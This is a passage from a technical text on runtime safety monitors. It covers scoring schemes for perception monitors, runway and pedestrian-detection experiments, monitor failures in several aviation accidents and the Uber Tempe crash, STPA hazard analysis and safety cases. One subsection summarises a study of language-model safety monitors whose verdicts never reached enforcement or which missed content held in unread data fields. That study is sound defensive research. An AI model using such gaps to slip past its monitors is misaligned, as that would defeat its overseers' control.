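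Even if a detector only has to recognise unfamiliar input, it can learn to do so only under certain conditions. It trains only on examples of normal operation and has to reject everything else. The task is learnable if, whatever the unfamiliar inputs turn out to be, enough training examples bring the detector's error rate as close as one likes to the lowest possible rate.

Detecting unfamiliar scenes is learnable in a world with a limited number of clearly distinct situations. Suppose normal operation consists of 1,000 equally common kinds of scene, and the detector always recognises kinds that appeared in its training data and rejects all others. After 1,000 training examples, about 37 per cent of the normal kinds have not yet appeared, so it rejects about 37 per cent of normal scenes. After 10,000 examples, it rejects about 1 in 20,000.

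This argument fails for camera images because they practically never repeat. A detector that accepted only images in its training data would reject practically every new image, however long it trained. A useful detector has to accept images similar to the training images, and its designers have to decide what counts as similar. If they choose average brightness, the detector will flag a dark tunnel but not a cow on the motorway. No amount of data from normal operation can show which measure of similarity will separate normal images from unfamiliar ones that nobody has collected.

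Suppose a detector's training set contains no snow. Snow may be a rare part of normal operation that the sample missed by chance, or it may be outside the conditions the car is meant for. The training data are the same in both cases, so the detector is too, and it must classify snow wrongly in one of them. More data would resolve this for snow, but some rarer condition would always still be missing.

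The argument from indistinguishable runs applies here too, because a grey, low-contrast picture might come from a healthy camera at dusk or a failing one at noon.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Researchers have scored perception monitors in many ways, which makes the results hard to compare. Guerin and colleagues propose three measures. They assume the system would be safe and do its job if its perception were always right. They give each course of events a safety score and a mission score.

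- Safety gain is the average safety score with the monitor minus the average without it.
- Residual hazard is the average safety score with flawless perception minus the average with the monitor.
- Availability cost is the average mission score without the monitor minus the average with it.

Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the hazard the unmonitored system posed, since the monitor either removes a hazard or leaves it. In the simplest version, the system loses one safety point for every wrong answer the monitor accepts and one mission point for every right answer it rejects. The table applies this scoring to a network that is wrong on 200 of 1,000 images.

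| Monitor | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects nothing | 0 of 200 | 0 of 800 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Rejects everything | 200 of 200 | 800 of 800 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Tosses a coin | 100 of 200 | 400 of 800 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Has some skill | 120 of 200 | 160 of 800 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Oracle | 200 of 200 | 0 of 800 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

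A high safety gain alone is little evidence of a monitor's skill, because a monitor that rejects every answer achieves the highest possible gain. Comparing the share of wrong answers a monitor rejects with the share of right answers it rejects helps to show its skill. These shares are equal for the coin, and 60 and 20 per cent respectively for the monitor with some skill.

The simple version treats all errors as equally bad. Guerin and colleagues point out that mistaking a 30 km/h speed limit sign for a 20 km/h sign matters much less than mistaking a stop sign for a 30 km/h sign. The full definitions can account for this difference, but engineers then have to state how bad each error is, which requires a hazard analysis of the whole vehicle.

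### Three monitors for finding a runway

Dario and colleagues applied these measures to a network that finds the runway in images from an aircraft coming in to land. They trained it on synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. Testing it on the same runways would have been too easy, because images of the same runway are so alike. They counted an answer as right only if the area shared by the network's rectangle and the true one was at least 70 per cent of the area the two covered together. By this standard, the network was wrong on 20.2 per cent of the test images.

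The researchers gave it one monitor of each main kind. The position monitor rejected an image if the aircraft was outside the normal approach path, for instance more than three nautical miles from the runway or rolled by more than ten degrees. The image monitor measured brightness, saturation, amount of detail and number of edges, and rejected images with an extreme value for any of them. The feature monitor compared the network's internal features with those from correct detections in training.

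The first three columns of figures in this table are theirs. The last two are the safety gain divided by the share of images on which the network was wrong, and the availability cost divided by the share on which it was right.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 23% | 20% |
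| Image | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 20% | 19% |
| Feature | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 48% | 39% |

Dario and colleagues stress that the monitors complement each other, since together they caught about half of the errors while each alone caught about a fifth. But most of the improvement comes from rejecting more images. Together the monitors rejected 41 per cent of all images, and rejecting that many at random would have caught 41 per cent of the errors. Only the feature monitor clearly did better than random rejection. For the other two, the gap between the last two columns is small enough to be due to chance.

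The position monitor may well have made no mistakes. It checks whether the aircraft is on the normal approach path, a written property that a program can check exactly. But this property is a poor guide to whether the network will find the runway, because the network often finds it from outside the path and often fails to find it from inside. Even a correct monitor of this property misses more than three-quarters of the network's errors. There can still be a good reason to reject images from outside the path, since the designers never promised that the network would work there.

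The researchers then damaged the test images in five ways, each at three levels of severity. Position data stayed the same, so they tested only the other two monitors. Some of the results, converted in the same way, are striking:

| Damage to the images | Network wrong on | Image monitor: wrong answers rejected | Image monitor: right answers rejected | Feature monitor: wrong answers rejected | Feature monitor: right answers rejected |
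|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, mild | 28% | 85% | 80% | 23% | 12% |
| Fog, mild | 24% | 37% | 41% | 21% | 10% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 39% | 16% | 22% | 16% | 18% |
| Random noise, severe | 82% | 100% | 100% | 6% | 46% |

In most cases, the image monitor rejected abnormal images, as its designers intended. In mild fog, however, it rejected a slightly larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable for damaged images because such images are rare in practice. They may be rare on average, but fog affects many images in a row, so the crew could lose the system for a whole approach.

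The feature monitor did worst under severe noise, where it rejected nearly half of the right answers and let through 94 per cent of the wrong ones. Dario and colleagues explain that such a monitor depends on the network and suffers from the same disturbances. This is a direct example of a common-cause fault. The monitor may also have done badly because it examines only the rectangles that the network draws. If noise prevents the network from finding any runway, the monitor has nothing to examine and raises no alarm.

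They conclude that monitors that reduce availability this much are not good enough for safety-critical systems. They chose simple monitors to illustrate the categories, so better monitors in each category probably exist.

### A monitor that learned from past misses

A monitor's alarms would be more useful if they came with a reason. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) presents a monitor that learns readable rules about when a car detector is unreliable. The researchers described each of 6,127 street images by its weather, road type, time of day and image quality measures, and recorded whether the detector had missed an object. A program then sorted similar conditions into groups, each represented by a typical image, and learned for each group whether to trust the detector. The paper calls the monitor fuzzy because an image can belong to a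 group to a greater or lesser degree.

The program found ten groups and marked two as unreliable. The typical image of one is a very dark city street on a clear night, which makes sense. The typical image of the other is a city street under an overcast sky by day. A snowy city street by day counted as reliable, so weather alone can't explain the result. An engineer can at least notice this oddity and investigate it, which would be much harder if the monitor were a neural network.

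The researchers tested the monitor on other images from the same collection, after excluding conditions like those in the two unreliable groups. They compared it with several standard learning methods and a monitor that decided at random. In the most important test, an error counted only if the detector missed a car in the region directly ahead, which happened in only about a dozen images.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
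|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.0015 | 0.0023 | 0.431 |
| Decision tree | 0.0011 | 0.0038 | 0.396 |
| Neural network | 0.0048 | 0.0009 | 0.769 |
| Fuzzy | 0 | 0.0050 | 0.032 |

Salvi and colleagues conclude that their fuzzy monitor improved safety more than the others while keeping the detector available. Their figures support only the claim about availability. The monitor caught none of the dangerous misses, and the detector stayed available because the monitor rarely rejected anything. The researchers attribute the low safety gain to excluding the unreliable conditions, which left few errors to catch, but the other monitors caught some of the errors under the same restriction. The neural network caught most of them, though it also needlessly rejected about three-quarters of the images.

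The comparison is also imprecise. Safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same total for every monitor, because all of them were applied to the same detector, but the totals in the table range from 0.0038 to 0.0057. With a dozen dangerous images, two or three more or fewer would change the ranking.

### From wrong images to accidents

A detector that misses a car in one image rarely causes a crash, because another image follows a tenth of a second later. In the system Salvi and colleagues consider, a tracking program keeps a record of each detected car and drops it only after nine misses in a row. Five more misses then lead to a collision. They put the detector's overall misperception rate in the permitted conditions at about 23 per cent. If misses were independent, the chance of 14 in a row would be about one in 800 million. But an unusual or badly lit car will probably look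 much the same in the next image, so the true chance could be anywhere between that figure and 23 per cent. Scoring the detector on separate images cannot narrow that range.

Guerin and colleagues measured the difference in a driving simulator. A car drives down a city street, a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars, and an emergency braking system has to stop the car in time. The system relies on a network that detects pedestrians. Its monitor stops the car if the image contrast is too low or if a detected object appears too suddenly to be plausible. The researchers ran the scene 53 times, for 220 frames each, with twelve kinds of image damage such as smoke, sun flare and missing pixels.

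| What the researchers scored | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong detections in single frames | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor looks good when judged frame by frame. It caught three-quarters of the detection errors and stopped the car unnecessarily in only 6.5 per cent of frames. Its results over whole runs were less impressive. Accidents would have occurred in 15 per cent of the runs without the monitor, and it prevented half of them but cut availability by 80 per cent.

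The availability figures differ so much because the simulated car never restarts after it stops, so one false alarm loses all the remaining frames. If false alarms were spread at random over 6.5 per cent of frames, the first would come after about 15 frames on average. A real car could drive on after a false alarm, although its passengers and the driver behind might not tolerate many. The safety figures may be too favourable, because the simulated car stops instantly when it brakes.

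In another of their tests, false alarms made the system less safe. The test involves a drone that has lost its position and must land in a city. A network marks areas without roads or buildings, and a monitor re-examines each proposed area at higher resolution and rejects it if it contains anything forbidden. If no area is left, the drone opens a parachute wherever it is, possibly above a road.

Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor for drone landing areas on 420 aerial images, most of them with added fog, blur or other damage. The monitor removed about 80 per cent of the hazard when scored on each proposed area, but about a third when scored on where the drone would come down. On some images it made the outcome worse, because it rejected a good landing area when there was no other. The area-by-area score does not reflect this, since it counts every rejection as safe. Whether a rejection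 is safe depends on what the system does next, so a monitor's score always includes an assumption about the fallback.

### Adding a learned detector to a verified monitor

Given these results, a designer may prefer to use a verified monitor to raise the alarm. Learned detectors can also contribute without weakening the proof, depending on how the system combines the two.

Suppose a car has a verified program that uses a laser scanner and provably detects every solid object above a certain size within 50 metres, as long as the scanner works. The car also has a learned detector that finds pedestrians and cars in camera images at up to 150 metres. If the car brakes whenever either raises an alarm, the proof about objects within 50 metres still holds, because the learned detector can add alarms but not cancel them. The learned detector can still raise false alarms, and the designer could make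 these less disruptive by letting it slow the car only gently and reserving full braking for the verified program.

If the learned detector is instead allowed to cancel alarms, every wrong classification is a possible collision, and the overall system is again only as safe as the network. Cancelling can be useful, for example when a laser scanner mistakes a cloud of exhaust for a solid object and a camera shows that it is harmless. But the proof holds only if the verified program can confirm the reason for cancelling from its own readings. In this case, it could check that laser pulses reach the road behind the cloud. Sha's sorting example works the same way.

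The verified program must also decide in time without relying on the learned detector. If the program waits for late camera results, or if both share a processor that the network overloads, the learned detector can delay the alarm even though it cannot cancel it.

### Zero misses on a benchmark

One dangerous miss on a benchmark is enough to prove that a monitor is imperfect, but no benchmark can prove that a monitor is perfect, partly for the statistical reasons that apply to any test and partly because of how people build perception benchmarks.

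The image monitor in the runway experiment achieved a residual hazard of zero on images with medium defocus blur, but only by rejecting practically all of them, including the 58 per cent on which the network was right. A residual hazard of zero is informative only if the availability cost is also low, and no monitor in the experiments above achieved both.

People also have to decide which answers count as correct. In the runway test, an answer with 69 per cent overlap counted as wrong and one with 71 per cent as right, although the aircraft might land equally well with either. If the researchers had set the limit at the more usual 50 per cent, fewer of the network's answers would probably have counted as errors, and the same monitor would have had a different score. These labels are not based on a written definition of a dangerous perception error, so a monitor that matched all of them would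 be perfect only by the standards of the people who drew the rectangles and set the limit.

The choice of images matters as much. Dario and colleagues used five kinds of damage from a published list, and Guerin and colleagues used twelve. A designer who knows the list can build a monitor that catches everything on it but has not been tested on other damage, such as ice on one half of the lens. Guerin and colleagues say that their measures apply only to one network in one set of operating conditions, and they do not expect a monitor to score the same with another network.

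## Accidents and faults in which the monitor did what it was told

Accidents can expose conditions that nobody thought to include in a benchmark. Investigators also reconstruct what each component received and did, so their reports often show which step failed. In several well-documented cases, the program correctly followed a rule that was wrong.

### A low-fuel warning that never reached the pilots

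On 8 February 2005, an Airbus A340 with 311 people on board was flying from Hong Kong to London when engine 1 lost power over the Netherlands. Twelve minutes later, engine 4 began to fail. The aircraft still carried more than 25 tonnes of fuel, but the two tanks feeding those engines were empty. The commander opened the valves that let the engines share fuel, engine 4 recovered, and the crew landed in Amsterdam on three engines.

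The AAIB's *Aircraft Accident Report 4/2007* (2007), the official British investigation, traces the problem to the two computers that move fuel into the tanks feeding the engines. The one with the better health rating controls the system. Almost eight hours before engine 1 failed, the computer in control lost its outputs, so it could neither move fuel nor send warnings. It stayed in control, probably because the other computer already had a worse rating.

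As the tank feeding engine 1 drained, the pilots should have received a series of warnings. The time of the back-up warning is estimated from how fast the tank was emptying.

| Time (UTC) | Fuel left in the tank | Warning due |
|---|---|---|
| 19:41 | 17,200 kg | No fuel arriving from the centre tank |
| 01:28 | 4,000 kg | No fuel arriving from the tail tank |
| 02:28 | 2,000 kg | No fuel arriving from the outer wing tanks |
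| 02:58 | 1,000 kg | Low fuel |
| About 03:05 | 704–840 kg | Low fuel, from the back-up |
| 03:28 | 0 | None (the engine loses power) |

The first four warnings had to come from the computer in charge, so none appeared. The back-up signal came from separate units that measure the fuel level. But the flight warning computer, which controls the alerts in the cockpit, used that signal only if both fuel computers had failed. Let *L* be the low-fuel signal from the computer in charge, *B* the back-up signal, and *F*₁ and *F*₂ the failures of the two fuel computers. The rule was:

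Warn if *L*, or if *B* and *F*₁ and *F*₂

On this flight, *L* never arrived. *B* was present, but one fuel computer was still sending data, so *F*₁ and *F*₂ were not both true and the rule called for no warning. Tests found no defect in the flight warning computers, and the fuel readings were good enough to show the danger, so the fault lay in the monitored property. It did not cover the case where one fuel computer was working but the one in charge was not.

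Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms, since a working fuel computer has more sensor data than the back-up. If so, the designers reduced false alarms by making the back-up depend on the system it was meant to check. The AAIB recommended that the back-up always be able to trigger the warning, and Airbus changed the rule to "warn if *L* or *B*". This probably adds few false alarms. When the fuel computers work, *L* comes first, at 1,000 kg, so *B* adds a false alarm only if the level measurement itself is wrong.

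Another monitor on the same aircraft did have a programming error. A checking processor inside each fuel computer should have detected that no low-fuel warning had gone out, and shut that computer down so that the other could take over. An oversight had left this function out of the installed software version. A proof that the program met its specification might well have exposed the error, but it would not have changed the rule in the flight warning computer.

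The pilots had little reason to suspect a problem. They opened the fuel page six times during the flight, for about 12 seconds at most, and the quantities were still green because only the computer in charge could turn them amber. A fault message for one fuel computer had appeared soon after take-off, and the crew had failed to reset the computer. But crews had stopped worrying about such messages, which appeared on about half of all flights with this type of aircraft, mostly because the clocks of two processors had drifted apart.

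### Real movement that looked like bad data

On 12 May 1997, American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, stalled near West Palm Beach, Florida. It rolled steeply to both sides and fell more than 3,000 feet, and one passenger suffered serious injuries. Meanwhile, white diagonal lines replaced the main flight displays.

The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1998), a letter from the American accident investigators, explains why the displays went blank. The computers that draw them check for unreliable data, and if the roll angle changes by more than 40 degrees a second, they reset and test themselves for several seconds. The flight recorder showed that the aircraft really had rolled that fast. By the captain's account, the displays were gone for two to three seconds, leaving only the standby instruments. The first officer said this happened "when the situation was at its gravest".

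The readings were right and the program followed its rule, but the rule treated rapid rolling as a sign of bad data. The false alarm triggered a harmful automatic response but did not cause the stall. NTSB (1997) attributed the accident to the crew, who let the aircraft get too slow and then used the wrong recovery technique.

The pilots believed the autothrottle was holding their speed at 210 knots, but it was not engaged. A steady amber label and three unlit green bars in the cockpit indicated this. On several other airliners, a flashing light or a sound continues until a pilot acknowledges that the autothrottle is off. The NTSB asked the regulator to consider whether the A300 needed something similar, because pilots can miss an accurate indication.

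Learmount describes a similar failure with a different cause on a smaller airliner. During an icing incident, both pilots' attitude displays went blank while the aircraft was rolling violently, well before it reached the roll and pitch rates that the displays were supposed to withstand. The production test did not go up to those rates, and the manufacturer had inferred that the displays would still work. These displays failed their specification, whereas the ones on Flight 903 met theirs, so a more demanding test against the specification would have exposed only the fault on the smaller airliner.

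### One bad unit among three

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when a command lasting less than two seconds made it pitch down suddenly. The movement threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 seriously.

Three units on the aircraft each measure its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. According to the Australian investigation, the ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), one unit had begun to send brief wrong values, or spikes, without marking them as faulty. The flight control computers normally used the average of units 1 and 2. If either differed greatly from the other two, the computers ignored the new values and used a stored one for 1.2 seconds. This worked for a single spike, but not for several 1.2 seconds apart.

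In this case the readings were bad, and the filter failed to reject them. This missed alarm about the data led to a false alarm about the aircraft, because the flight control computers carried out their algorithm correctly and reacted as though the angle of attack were dangerously high.

Peer reviews, a safety assessment, simulations and tests had all missed this weakness. The ATSB knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours in which the weakness had changed an aircraft's path. That rate was low enough to meet the numerical certification requirement for an effect of this severity.

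### A pedestrian whose classification kept changing

On 18 March 2018, an experimental Uber car struck and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024), the car's sensors picked up the woman and the bicycle, and the software treated them as an obstacle. But in the last five seconds, the software kept changing and resetting its classification of them. It did not brake until a fraction of a second before the collision.

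Five seconds should have been enough, since only 1.1 seconds of warning are needed at 80 km/h on a dry road. The failure therefore came between detecting something and deciding to brake. Ladkin does not say whether the software followed its specification, so this case is weaker evidence of a bad property than the three aircraft cases.

The car also had an automatic braking system from its manufacturer, Volvo, which Uber had disabled in favour of its own. It is unclear from this account whether Volvo's system would have saved the woman, but disabling it removed a second monitor that might have failed in a different way.

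### Could a better property have been perfect?

Littlewood and Rushby argue from the A340 and Flight 903 that fidelity is a matter of reliability, not perfection, because a monitored property is only a model of something outside the computer. The 40-degree limit, for example, may work well on thousands of ordinary flights and fail in a stall. They conclude that there is little point in demanding a near-perfect program to check a property that poorly indicates the hazard.

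For the A340, they propose monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks, instead of waiting for one tank to run low. This would have caught the problem much earlier. By 19:41, the tank feeding engine 1 had fallen below its normal range while more than five tonnes remained in the centre tank, and the engine ran for almost eight more hours. With that much time, the threshold would not have to be exact.

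However, the A340 already had this check. It was the first warning in the table, and it never appeared because the computer responsible for it had lost its outputs. The better property would have helped only in a separate monitor with its own connection to the cockpit, and that monitor would still have depended on accurate fuel gauges. After an ATR 72 accident off Palermo later in 2005, Italian investigators asked the European regulator to consider requiring low-fuel warnings that are independent of the gauges.

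A fuel monitor should also distinguish a failed transfer from a leak. Opening the valves between the engines saved engine 4, but if a tank is leaking, the same action can drain the remaining fuel faster. The A340's crew at first suspected a leak and sent a pilot to look at the wing. A monitor could have added the fuel burned to the fuel remaining and compared the total with the amount loaded. The two figures would have agreed, ruling out a large leak but not a very small one.

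No threshold could have been perfect on Flight 903, because a reading of 50 degrees of roll a second could come from a broken sensor or from an aircraft really rolling that fast. A second, independent measurement of roll could distinguish the two cases. Littlewood and Rushby doubt that anyone could have built a much better monitor within that subsystem, and suggest larger changes, such as checksums to detect whether data changed on the way to the display. A milder response to the alarm, such as a caution beside the roll display, would also have helped.

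The best candidate for a perfect property comes from the A330. ATSB (2011) reports that Airbus redesigned the algorithm so that wrong data from any one unit could not affect it. One way to do this is to use the middle of the three units' values. Suppose the true angle is 2 degrees and the units report 50, 2.1 and 1.9. The average of the first two is about 26 degrees, but the middle value is 2.1. The middle value always lies within the range of the two good values, whatever the faulty unit reports.

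This guarantee holds as long as no more than one unit is wrong. The ATSB counted three episodes of this kind of spiking in 128 million hours of operation. If units failed independently at that rate, two of an aircraft's three units would start spiking in the same hour about once in 600 trillion hours. But two of the three episodes involved the same unit, so the units were not equally prone to the fault. Something that affects two sensors at once, such as ice, could also be far more common than that estimate.

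In Tempe, a property that did not depend on the object's classification would probably have been better, such as requiring the car to brake for anything solid moving into its path. But the monitor would still have to predict movement. A person standing at the kerb may step out or stay there, and both can look the same until it is too late to stop.

These cases suggest a qualification to Littlewood and Rushby's argument. Engineers can prove that a property matches a hazard exactly under a stated assumption, such as "at most one unit is wrong". The assumption can hold on one flight and fail on the next, so the remaining doubt is still about how often it fails, as Littlewood and Rushby say. But it is easier to collect evidence about one explicit assumption than about whether a rule like "40 degrees a second" generally works.

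### Safety monitors that lost sight of the evidence

Similar failures occur in software built around language models. Its safety monitors may read a user's messages, the model's calls to other programs, or the results of a detector. They depend on the surrounding framework to deliver this information and act on their verdicts. In *Monitor-Validity Failures*, Liao (2026) confirmed 18 cases, across 11 groups of projects, in which this connection between monitor and framework was broken.

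In one case, a detector correctly recognised forbidden text and returned a positive result, but the framework did not connect that result to the decision to block the output, so the text went through. As on the A340, one component detected the problem and the next did not use its signal.

Liao started from public repairs and 195 reports that looked relevant. To confirm a case, he placed a harmless marker only in the part of the data that the repair concerned, then ran the versions from before and after the repair. He counted a case if the old version missed the marker or failed to act on it, and the new version handled it correctly. He excluded cases where the old version crashed or blocked everything, because those failures are easy to notice.

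The 18 cases fall into four groups:

- The information had moved to a part of the data that the monitor did not read.
- The monitor reached the right result, but the result did not lead to the intended action.
- Two parts of the data described the same event differently, and the monitor relied on the wrong one.
- The framework had begun to accept a new kind of input, such as images, before anyone had extended the monitor to cover it.

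In 14 of the 18 cases, the fault affected an enforcement decision, such as whether to block an output or interrupt an action. In the other four, it affected safety prompts, checks or records. Nine of the 18 cases involved protection that the old version should already have provided, eight involved new kinds of input that an existing policy should have covered, and one fitted neither description.

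Proving the monitor program correct would not have prevented most of these failures, because the program can handle its input correctly but never receive the dangerous content. Liao recommends repeating the marker test whenever the framework changes. The test takes little effort and can check a known path, but it cannot reveal a path the tester has not thought of.

The study is good evidence that such faults occur in real projects, but it does not show how common they are. Liao chose cases he could reproduce reliably, all from faults that someone had already found and repaired. He also did not show that any of the monitors had worked before an update and stopped working after it.

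### Successes and near misses

Accident records have the same limitation. A monitor that raises the right alarm usually leads to an uneventful landing, which gets no long report. The A340's rule may have suppressed hundreds of false fuel warnings before it suppressed a real one, or none. The incident shows that the rule was imperfect, but without that number we can't tell whether it did more harm than good.

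The same gap makes it hard to judge a repair. Raising the limit on Flight 903 from 40 to 80 degrees a second might have kept the displays on, but it would have let through any false readings between those values. Nobody can weigh blank displays against false readings without knowing how often such readings occur. Airbus told the NTSB that this was the first reported reset during an upset, but a crew might not report a display that went blank for only two seconds.

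Records can be incomplete even for an investigated flight. The A340's flight recorder sampled the fuel computers' fault status every four seconds, so it could miss a fault that lasted three seconds. Each fuel computer stored only its last eight faults, and later ones had overwritten the first. The AAIB therefore could not establish the full sequence of events. Crews also did not have to log a single fuel-computer fault if a reset cleared it, which removed some of the evidence that might have prompted an earlier investigation.

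The faulty unit had produced the same kind of spikes on the same A330 in September 2006, two years before the accident, but the aircraft did not pitch down. Flights that end normally rarely get a full investigation, but one in 2006 might have exposed the weakness in the filter before anyone was hurt.

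## Hazard analysis and safety cases as evidence for the choice of property

The designers of the A340's fuel warning and the A330's data filter had not foreseen the conditions in which these systems failed. Engineers try to foresee such conditions through hazard analysis, a structured search for the ways a system could cause harm. They set out the results, along with their tests and proofs, in a safety case. This work provides most of the evidence that a monitor checks the right property and that no hazard is missing from the list. This evidence is weaker than a proof about a program because it depends on which questions people thought to ask.

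### From a loss to a monitored property

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), the method in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, treats a system as a set of controllers that give commands. Analysts look for commands that would be dangerous in some situation, even if no component has failed. Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues (2022), in *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection*, applied it to a simulated emergency brake in five steps:

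1. They named the losses to prevent, including injury or death in a collision and damage to property.
2. They named the hazards that could lead to those losses, such as too little distance to the most important object ahead, or an inappropriate speed. Each hazard, turned round, gives a constraint, such as "the car must always keep a safe distance from that object".
3. They drew a diagram of who controls what. The brake controller can warn the driver and apply the brakes in three stages. It also sends the speed controller a status signal (1, 2 or 3 for the stage, 0 for no braking), so that the speed controller releases the throttle.
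4. They listed unsafe commands. For every command, analysts ask what happens if it is missing, if it comes when it should not, if it comes too early or too late, and if it ends too soon or lasts too long. The answer depends on the situation, such as whether the road is dry or snowy.
5. They looked for ways in which each unsafe command could arise, and wrote a property to detect each one.

In one of their scenarios, the speed controller keeps the throttle open while the brakes are on. They found three possible causes, each of which needs its own monitor:

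| Cause | Monitored property | Place of the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| The speed controller ignores the status signal | If the status is 1, 2 or 3, the throttle is released | Speed controller |
| The status signal arrives late | Successive messages arrive less than a set time apart | Network |
| The brake controller brakes but leaves the status at 0 | If the deceleration exceeds a set value, the status is not 0 | Brake controller |

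Gautham and colleagues then injected the fault in the last row into the simulation. Within four seconds, the distance to the object ahead fell to 1.9 metres, below the safe minimum of 2.4. The monitor in the brake controller raised the alarm well before that. The other two raised no alarm because their own properties still held. The status was 0, so an open throttle was allowed, and the messages were arriving on time.

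In this test, the researchers injected only faults that their analysis had already found, so the test is good evidence that the monitors catch the listed causes but no evidence that the list is complete. The properties also need careful wording. In the last row, "deceleration" has to mean the deceleration that the brake controller requests. If it meant the car's measured deceleration, a driver who braked hard without help from the system would set off a false alarm.

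### Do different methods find the same hazards?

STPA competes with two older methods. Fault tree analysis starts from a known hazard and works down to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the ways each component could fail and works up to the consequences. According to the *STPA Handbook*, STPA can identify problems early in development that engineers previously discovered only once a system was in use.

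*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) is the best direct test of this, though it is small. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner randomly divided 21 students into three groups of seven. The students applied the three methods to the software of a train door, an anti-lock brake and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. STPA produced more distinct safety requirements than the other two methods but took longer, and both differences were statistically significant. The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use.

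Other comparisons have reached different conclusions. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues applied FMEA to a forward collision avoidance system that they had already analysed with STPA, and the two methods gave similar results. The earlier analysis, *Hazard Analysis Using STPA* by Sulaman et al., found 14 inadequate commands or events in the first step, with a moderate amount of work. Teikari, who reviewed hazard analysis methods for nuclear control systems, reports that in some systems STPA has found faults that the traditional methods missed.

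Some of the favourable evidence comes from people with a stake in the method. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner report that Leveson, who invented STPA, and her colleagues studied an aircraft wheel brake and found hazards that the standard aviation process had omitted, especially ones involving software and people. In *A system safety approach for tomographic treatment*, Yamaguchi and Thomas (2019), the latter a co-author of the handbook, compared STPA with FMEA on a radiotherapy system and judged STPA effective.

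None of these studies could measure what share of all hazards a method found, because nobody had a complete list to compare against. Two independent analyses allow a rough estimate. Suppose one team finds 40 hazards, another finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The first team found 20 of the second team's 30, or two-thirds. If it also found two-thirds of all hazards, there are 60 in total. The teams found 50 between them, so about ten are missing from both lists.

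This calculation, which biologists use to count fish, assumes that the teams find hazards independently. Two teams with the same training will tend to overlook the same obscure hazards. Their lists then overlap more than they would by chance, and the estimate of how many hazards both missed is too low. So it makes sense to give the teams different methods, even if neither method is better.

### Why nobody can prove that the list is complete

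A complete list of hazards is easy to write if the hazards are vague. "The car hurts somebody" covers everything, but no monitor can check it. Analysts have to replace broad descriptions with measurable ones, and they can lose a hazard each time they do. For example, Gautham and colleagues' "inappropriate speed" covers a flooded road, but the distance to an object does not. To monitor inappropriate speed, however, somebody has to specify what speed is inappropriate for each depth of water.

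STPA can be exhaustive relative to its own diagram. The brake controller has three outputs, and each can go wrong in four ways, so there are 12 questions for every situation. If ten yes-or-no facts describe a situation, such as whether the road is wet, there are 1,024 situations and 12,288 questions, all of which a computer can list. But if nobody thought of a car being towed on a rope a few metres behind another vehicle, none of those questions is about towing.

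Specialists from industry and academia discussed this problem at a seminar in 2024. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) reports their view that formal methods give proofs that depend on context, never absolute ones, and that verifying the decisions of AI systems in unforeseeable situations is an unsolved challenge.

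One reply is to restrict the operating conditions. A shuttle that runs by day on a fenced track at 20 km/h can meet far fewer things than a car in a city, and its operator controls most of them, so its hazard list may well be complete in practice. On public roads, a restricted car also has to detect when it is leaving the permitted conditions and get out safely. If fog falls on a motorway, a car that may not drive in fog still has to reach somewhere it can stop. Troubitsyna and colleagues report that companies define operating conditions inconsistently, and that there is no common view of how much risk to accept when a vehicle leaves them.

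A causal model can also shorten the list. If a car hits a stationary obstacle, logic guarantees that the brakes either came on too late or did not slow the car enough. There is no such guarantee that a list of the causes of poor grip is complete, since they include ice, water, oil, gravel, wet leaves and many others. A monitor can avoid listing them by checking the effect they share. If it compares the car's deceleration with what the brakes should achieve, it detects poor grip from any cause, including one that nobody has thought of.

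The disadvantage of monitoring the effect is that it comes later than the cause. The ModelPlex check, for example, could reveal a damp road only after braking had begun. Gautham and colleagues' simulation shows the same trade-off. When they flooded the car's network with messages to delay the distance readings, a monitor on the network detected the attack much earlier than one that checked whether the car was slowing down as it should. But the second monitor would also have reacted to delays with other causes. Designers should probably use both kinds of monitor where possible.

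Operators can also revise the list of hazards from experience. Suppose a fleet has recorded 200 dangerous situations, and 12 of them are each the only one of their kind. The Good-Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, puts the chance that the next dangerous situation will be of a new kind at about 12/200, or 6 per cent. An operator can track whether this figure falls over the years. The estimate relies on the future resembling the past, so it does not apply to a new city or a new version of the software.

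Learning about an unlisted hazard from experience requires somebody to encounter it first. Much of this learning can come from minor incidents, if engineers study them. Ladkin reports that Uber's 40 experimental cars had been in 37 incidents, many of them collisions, in the year and a half before the death in Tempe.

### How a safety case joins the evidence

A safety case starts with a claim and divides it into smaller claims, until each is small enough for a test, a proof or an analysis to support it. For a braking monitor, the main claim might be that on dry, straight roads by day, at up to 80 km/h, the car brakes in time for stationary vehicles. The four links from the hazard to the alarm suggest how to divide it. The doubts in this table are invented to show how they combine:

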